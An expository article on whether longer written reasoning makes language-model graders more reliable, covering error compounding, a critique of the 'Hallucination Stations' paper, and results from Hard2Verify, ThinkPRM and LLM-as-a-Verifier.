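A chain of dependent steps fails if any step contains an uncorrected mistake. If each step is right with probability a, independently of the others, all n steps are right with probability aⁿ. At 99.9 per cent accuracy per step, a chain of 1,000 steps has about a 37 per cent chance (0.999^1000) of being entirely right.

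| Accuracy per step | All of 100 steps right | All of 1,000 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 99.99% | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| 99.999% | 99.9% | 99.0% |

In the cup game, one mistake in the order carries through to the end, because later shuffles move the cups without correcting it. A second mistake can cancel the first, but this is rare. A grader that makes one mistake per 1,000 steps would wrongly reject about 63 per cent of correct claims about a log of 1,000 shuffles. It would accept a wrong claim only if its own wrong order happened to match the claimed one, which has a probability of about 0.63/119, or 0.5 per cent.

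The same mistakes would be worse on yes-or-no questions, because a grader that has lost track of the calculation could reach the wrong answer half the time. A wrong claim would then match the grader's answer.

More computation can correct such errors if they are independent. If the grader works out each step three times and takes the majority answer, it does three times as much computation, but the chance of a wrong step falls from 0.001 to about 0.000003, and all 1,000 steps are correct 99.7 per cent of the time. The grader could also repeat the whole chain, but it should then take the vote on the final order instead of the verdict. With eleven independent chains, the correct order would be the most common about 92 per cent of the time, because wrong chains end in many different orders. A majority vote among the eleven verdicts would accept a correct claim only 18 per cent of the time, since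 most of the chains would reject it.

Real mistakes are rarely independent. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians marked 1,860 steps in 200 AI-written solutions to recent competition problems. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were entirely correct. The mathematicians counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake, so one early error could make many later steps count as wrong.

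### "Hallucination Stations"

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations On Some Basic Limitations of Transformer-Based Language Models*, argue from the total number of operations instead of depth. A transformer that reads N tokens, each represented by d numbers, does on the order of N² × d operations. They conclude that the model cannot correctly do a task that needs more operations than that. Their theorem is that a model given a task "of complexity O(n³) or higher", where n is less than N, "will unavoidably hallucinate". They add that a second model cannot reliably check the first one's answer, because checking would take at least as many operations as doing the task.

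The paper attracted attention after *Wired* featured it. Landymore's *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds* described it as a proof that there is a hard limit on what AI agents can do. The paper's argument starts from the true premise that no machine can finish a task in fewer operations than the task requires, but several of the later steps fail.

One problem is that N² × d covers only the computation needed to read the prompt and produce one token, and each further token adds more. Tomlinson and colleagues give a sound version of the argument. If a problem needs t(n) steps on any computer, and one forward pass takes about n² steps, the chain must have at least about t(n)/n² tokens. A problem that needs n⁴ steps would require at least about n² tokens. This sets a minimum length for the chain, but it does not rule out a right answer. It also gives few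 useful bounds, because theorists can almost never prove that a particular problem needs much more than n steps.

The comparison between n³ and N² × d also fails in one of the paper's own examples. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the textbook method takes about n³ multiplications. If each entry takes a token, a prompt containing both matrices has at least 2n² tokens, so N² is at least 4n⁴, which is more than n³. One pass therefore has enough operations to multiply the matrices. It also has enough depth in principle, because a circuit can do all the multiplications at once and then add up the products, and both steps are in TC0. A real model might still fail for other reasons.

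Sikka and Sikka report that a Llama model with 3 billion parameters does about 109 billion operations on any 17-token prompt, far more than the million multiplications needed to multiply two 100 × 100 matrices.

The paper cites the time hierarchy theorem for its proof. By this theorem, a computer can solve more problems when it has more time. This guarantees that some problems need more than a given amount of time, but it doesn't identify them or imply that every task with an n³ method needs n³ steps. An O(n³) running time is an upper bound for one method, and a faster method may exist.

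The claim about checking has a simple counterexample. Suppose someone claims that the product of two matrices A and B is C. A checker can choose a random list x of zeros and ones and compare A(Bx) with Cx, which avoids multiplying A by B. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so the chance that twenty independent tests all miss the error is at most one in a million. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, twenty tests take at most about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the textbook method of computing the product. Rūsiņš Freivalds published this technique in the 1970s.

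Sikka and Sikka's main example of checking that takes a lot of computation is the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through n cities. To confirm that a route is the shortest, they compare it with every other route. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10^16 routes. They acknowledge that this assumes the checker uses no bounds or other shortcuts. If shortcuts are allowed, a standard exact method that stores the best partial routes takes only about 420 million steps for 20 cities. It takes only the addition of 20 distances to check a different claim, that a route is shorter than 500 kilometres.

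The example is still hard to grade, because no known method can confirm a bare claim of "shortest" in polynomial time for every map. A long chain of thought wouldn't change that unless such a method exists. This limit applies to every computer, so it isn't evidence of a special weakness in graders built from transformers.

Sikka and Sikka expect reasoning models to have the same limitation, for two reasons. First, each pass still performs the same amount of computation, and a single step may need more. Second, the models' token budgets are much too small for many complex tasks. The theorems of Li and colleagues and of Merrill and Sabharwal counter the first reason, because a model can divide a large computation into steps small enough for one pass. The second reason is correct for a fixed budget, and the lower bounds on chain length describe the same restriction.

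As evidence, "Hallucination Stations" cites a study by Apple researchers in which reasoning models failed abruptly on larger versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. Solving it with 20 discs takes at least 1,048,575 moves, so a model that has to list them all will run out of tokens. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, reply that features of the experiment confound the Apple study's conclusion. Nobody seems to have published a detailed technical reply to "Hallucination Stations" itself. The paper accepts that several models working together, or a model combined with more rigorous tools, can do more than a single model.

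### Longer reasoning on olympiad proofs

Direct tests of graders are more informative than either set of theorems, although they rarely isolate the effect of depth. The solutions in *Hard2Verify* came from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and most of the problems were open-ended, so a grader could seldom succeed just by recognising the right final answer. For each grader, Pandit and colleagues measured the share of right steps that it passed, P, and the share of wrong steps that it failed, F. They combined the two as

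balanced F1 = 2PF/(P + F).

A grader that passes every step has an F score of 0. OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, and its GPT-5, can each reason at low, medium or high effort. Moving from low to high effort raised the score from 59.69 to 70.93 for gpt-oss-20B, from 61.46 to 74.64 for gpt-oss-120B, and by about 12 per cent, to 85.83, for GPT-5.

Pandit and colleagues collected 32 low-effort verdicts from gpt-oss-20B on each item, and majority votes among 4 to 16 of them were no better than a single verdict. The researchers suggest that checking steps is inherently sequential, so reasoning longer about each step helps more than combining several brief judgments.

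That explanation fits the data, but the theory of shallow circuits gives some reason to doubt it. These solutions were written step by step, and a grader can check all the steps in parallel if they are small enough. Voting would also have failed if most of the samples shared the same error.

Weak graders in this test shared an obvious error: they passed nearly everything. GPT-4.1, which has no built-in reasoning mode, had a balanced F1 of 24.66, and its average of P and F was 56.17 per cent. These figures imply that it failed only about 2 per cent of right steps but passed about 86 per cent of wrong ones. Another grader accepted a general claim that the solution had proved for only one input. Catching that mistake takes attention to what the claim requires, but not necessarily a long calculation.

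The form of the instructions also made a large difference. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was told to find the first wrong step in each solution, its balanced F1 was 52.46. When it was told to judge every step, and the researchers picked out the first one it marked wrong, its score was 62.78. The same change lowered the score of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B from 45.18 to 33.55. Longer reasoning may help partly by making a capable grader look at each step separately.

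### Comparing one-pass and reasoning graders

All the effort settings in that experiment involve some written reasoning. *Process Reward Models That Think*, by Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), comes closer to comparing a single pass with written reasoning. It builds on earlier work such as *Generative Verifiers* (2024), which treated grading as writing text instead of computing a score from the network's last layer. Khalifa and colleagues trained two graders from the same 14-billion-parameter model, one to score steps directly and the other, ThinkPRM, to write an analysis of each step first.

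The direct grader was trained on about 712,000 human labels on individual steps. ThinkPRM was trained on only 1,000 written analyses, covering about 8,000 labelled steps, but did better on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a mathematical solution. On 200 of the harder ProcessBench problems, its F1 score was 15 points higher than the direct grader's when the researchers made it recheck its work. ThinkPRM also did better on subjects outside its training. When the graders selected among answers, its selections were right 8 per cent more often on physics questions and 4.5 per cent more often on programming problems. ThinkPRM helped most on difficult problems.

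This is good evidence that written reasoning can produce a better grader, but it doesn't isolate the effect of depth. The base model had already learned to reason in writing, so ThinkPRM could use that ability, whereas the direct grader had to learn a new kind of output. The two graders also had different training data.

Longer chains did not always help. Before the extra training, the same base model often repeated itself, tried to solve the problem instead of checking the solution, or ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict. Its accurate chains were usually shorter than 3,000 tokens, while many inaccurate ones reached 7,000 to 8,000. Khalifa and colleagues also found that once ThinkPRM had marked one step wrong, it became more likely to mark later steps wrong; a chain lets the grader build on its earlier conclusions, including mistaken ones.

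Their results on parallel sampling differ from those of Pandit and colleagues. With the same number of tokens, averaging several independent ThinkPRM analyses worked about as well as making one analysis longer, and sometimes slightly better. However, ThinkPRM's samples were full analyses, while gpt-oss-20B's were low-effort ones. A grader may need a certain amount of reasoning to notice an error at all, after which averaging is as useful as further reasoning, though neither experiment tested this directly.

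Reasoning has made less difference on tasks that involve less mathematics. The cheap models that Rao and Callison-Burch tested on essays and chatbot replies were seldom significantly worse than reasoning models, and the graders that Villuri and colleagues studied were about as accurate whether or not they wrote out their reasoning first. One would expect these results if most such judgments need little serial computation, but also if the graders reasoned poorly.

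### Separating depth from other causes

Some improvements in grading come from changes that add no serial work. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose between successful and failed attempts at computer tasks. They averaged all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking the most probable one. Going from the coarsest scale to one with 20 levels raised accuracy from 73.1 to 77.5 per cent. The finer scale preserved small differences that rounding had hidden, without giving the grader any new information about the attempts.

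Repeating the evaluation 16 times raised accuracy from 74.7 to 77.4 per cent. Combining separate judgments on three criteria gave 78.3 per cent, compared with at most 76.4 per cent for any single criterion. All these evaluations can run in parallel. When a reasoning grader does better than a one-pass grader, part of the difference could likewise come from less noise or from considering more criteria.

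The number of tokens also overstates how much serial work a grader does. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study of open reasoning models in which 30 to 60 per cent of the written steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions. If half of a grader's chain has no effect on its verdict, the useful depth is at most that of the other half, and may be much less if those steps don't depend on one another.

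An experiment could separate these causes by giving the same grader two versions of each solution, one with only the final answer and one with every step written out. The grader would judge each version in one pass, with filler, with several short chains, and with one long chain with the same total number of tokens. If depth is the cause, the long chain should have its largest advantage on bare answers to serial problems and little when every step is visible. If the long chain helps equally in both cases, closer attention or better use of training is a more likely cause. Nobody seems to have run this comparison on graders.
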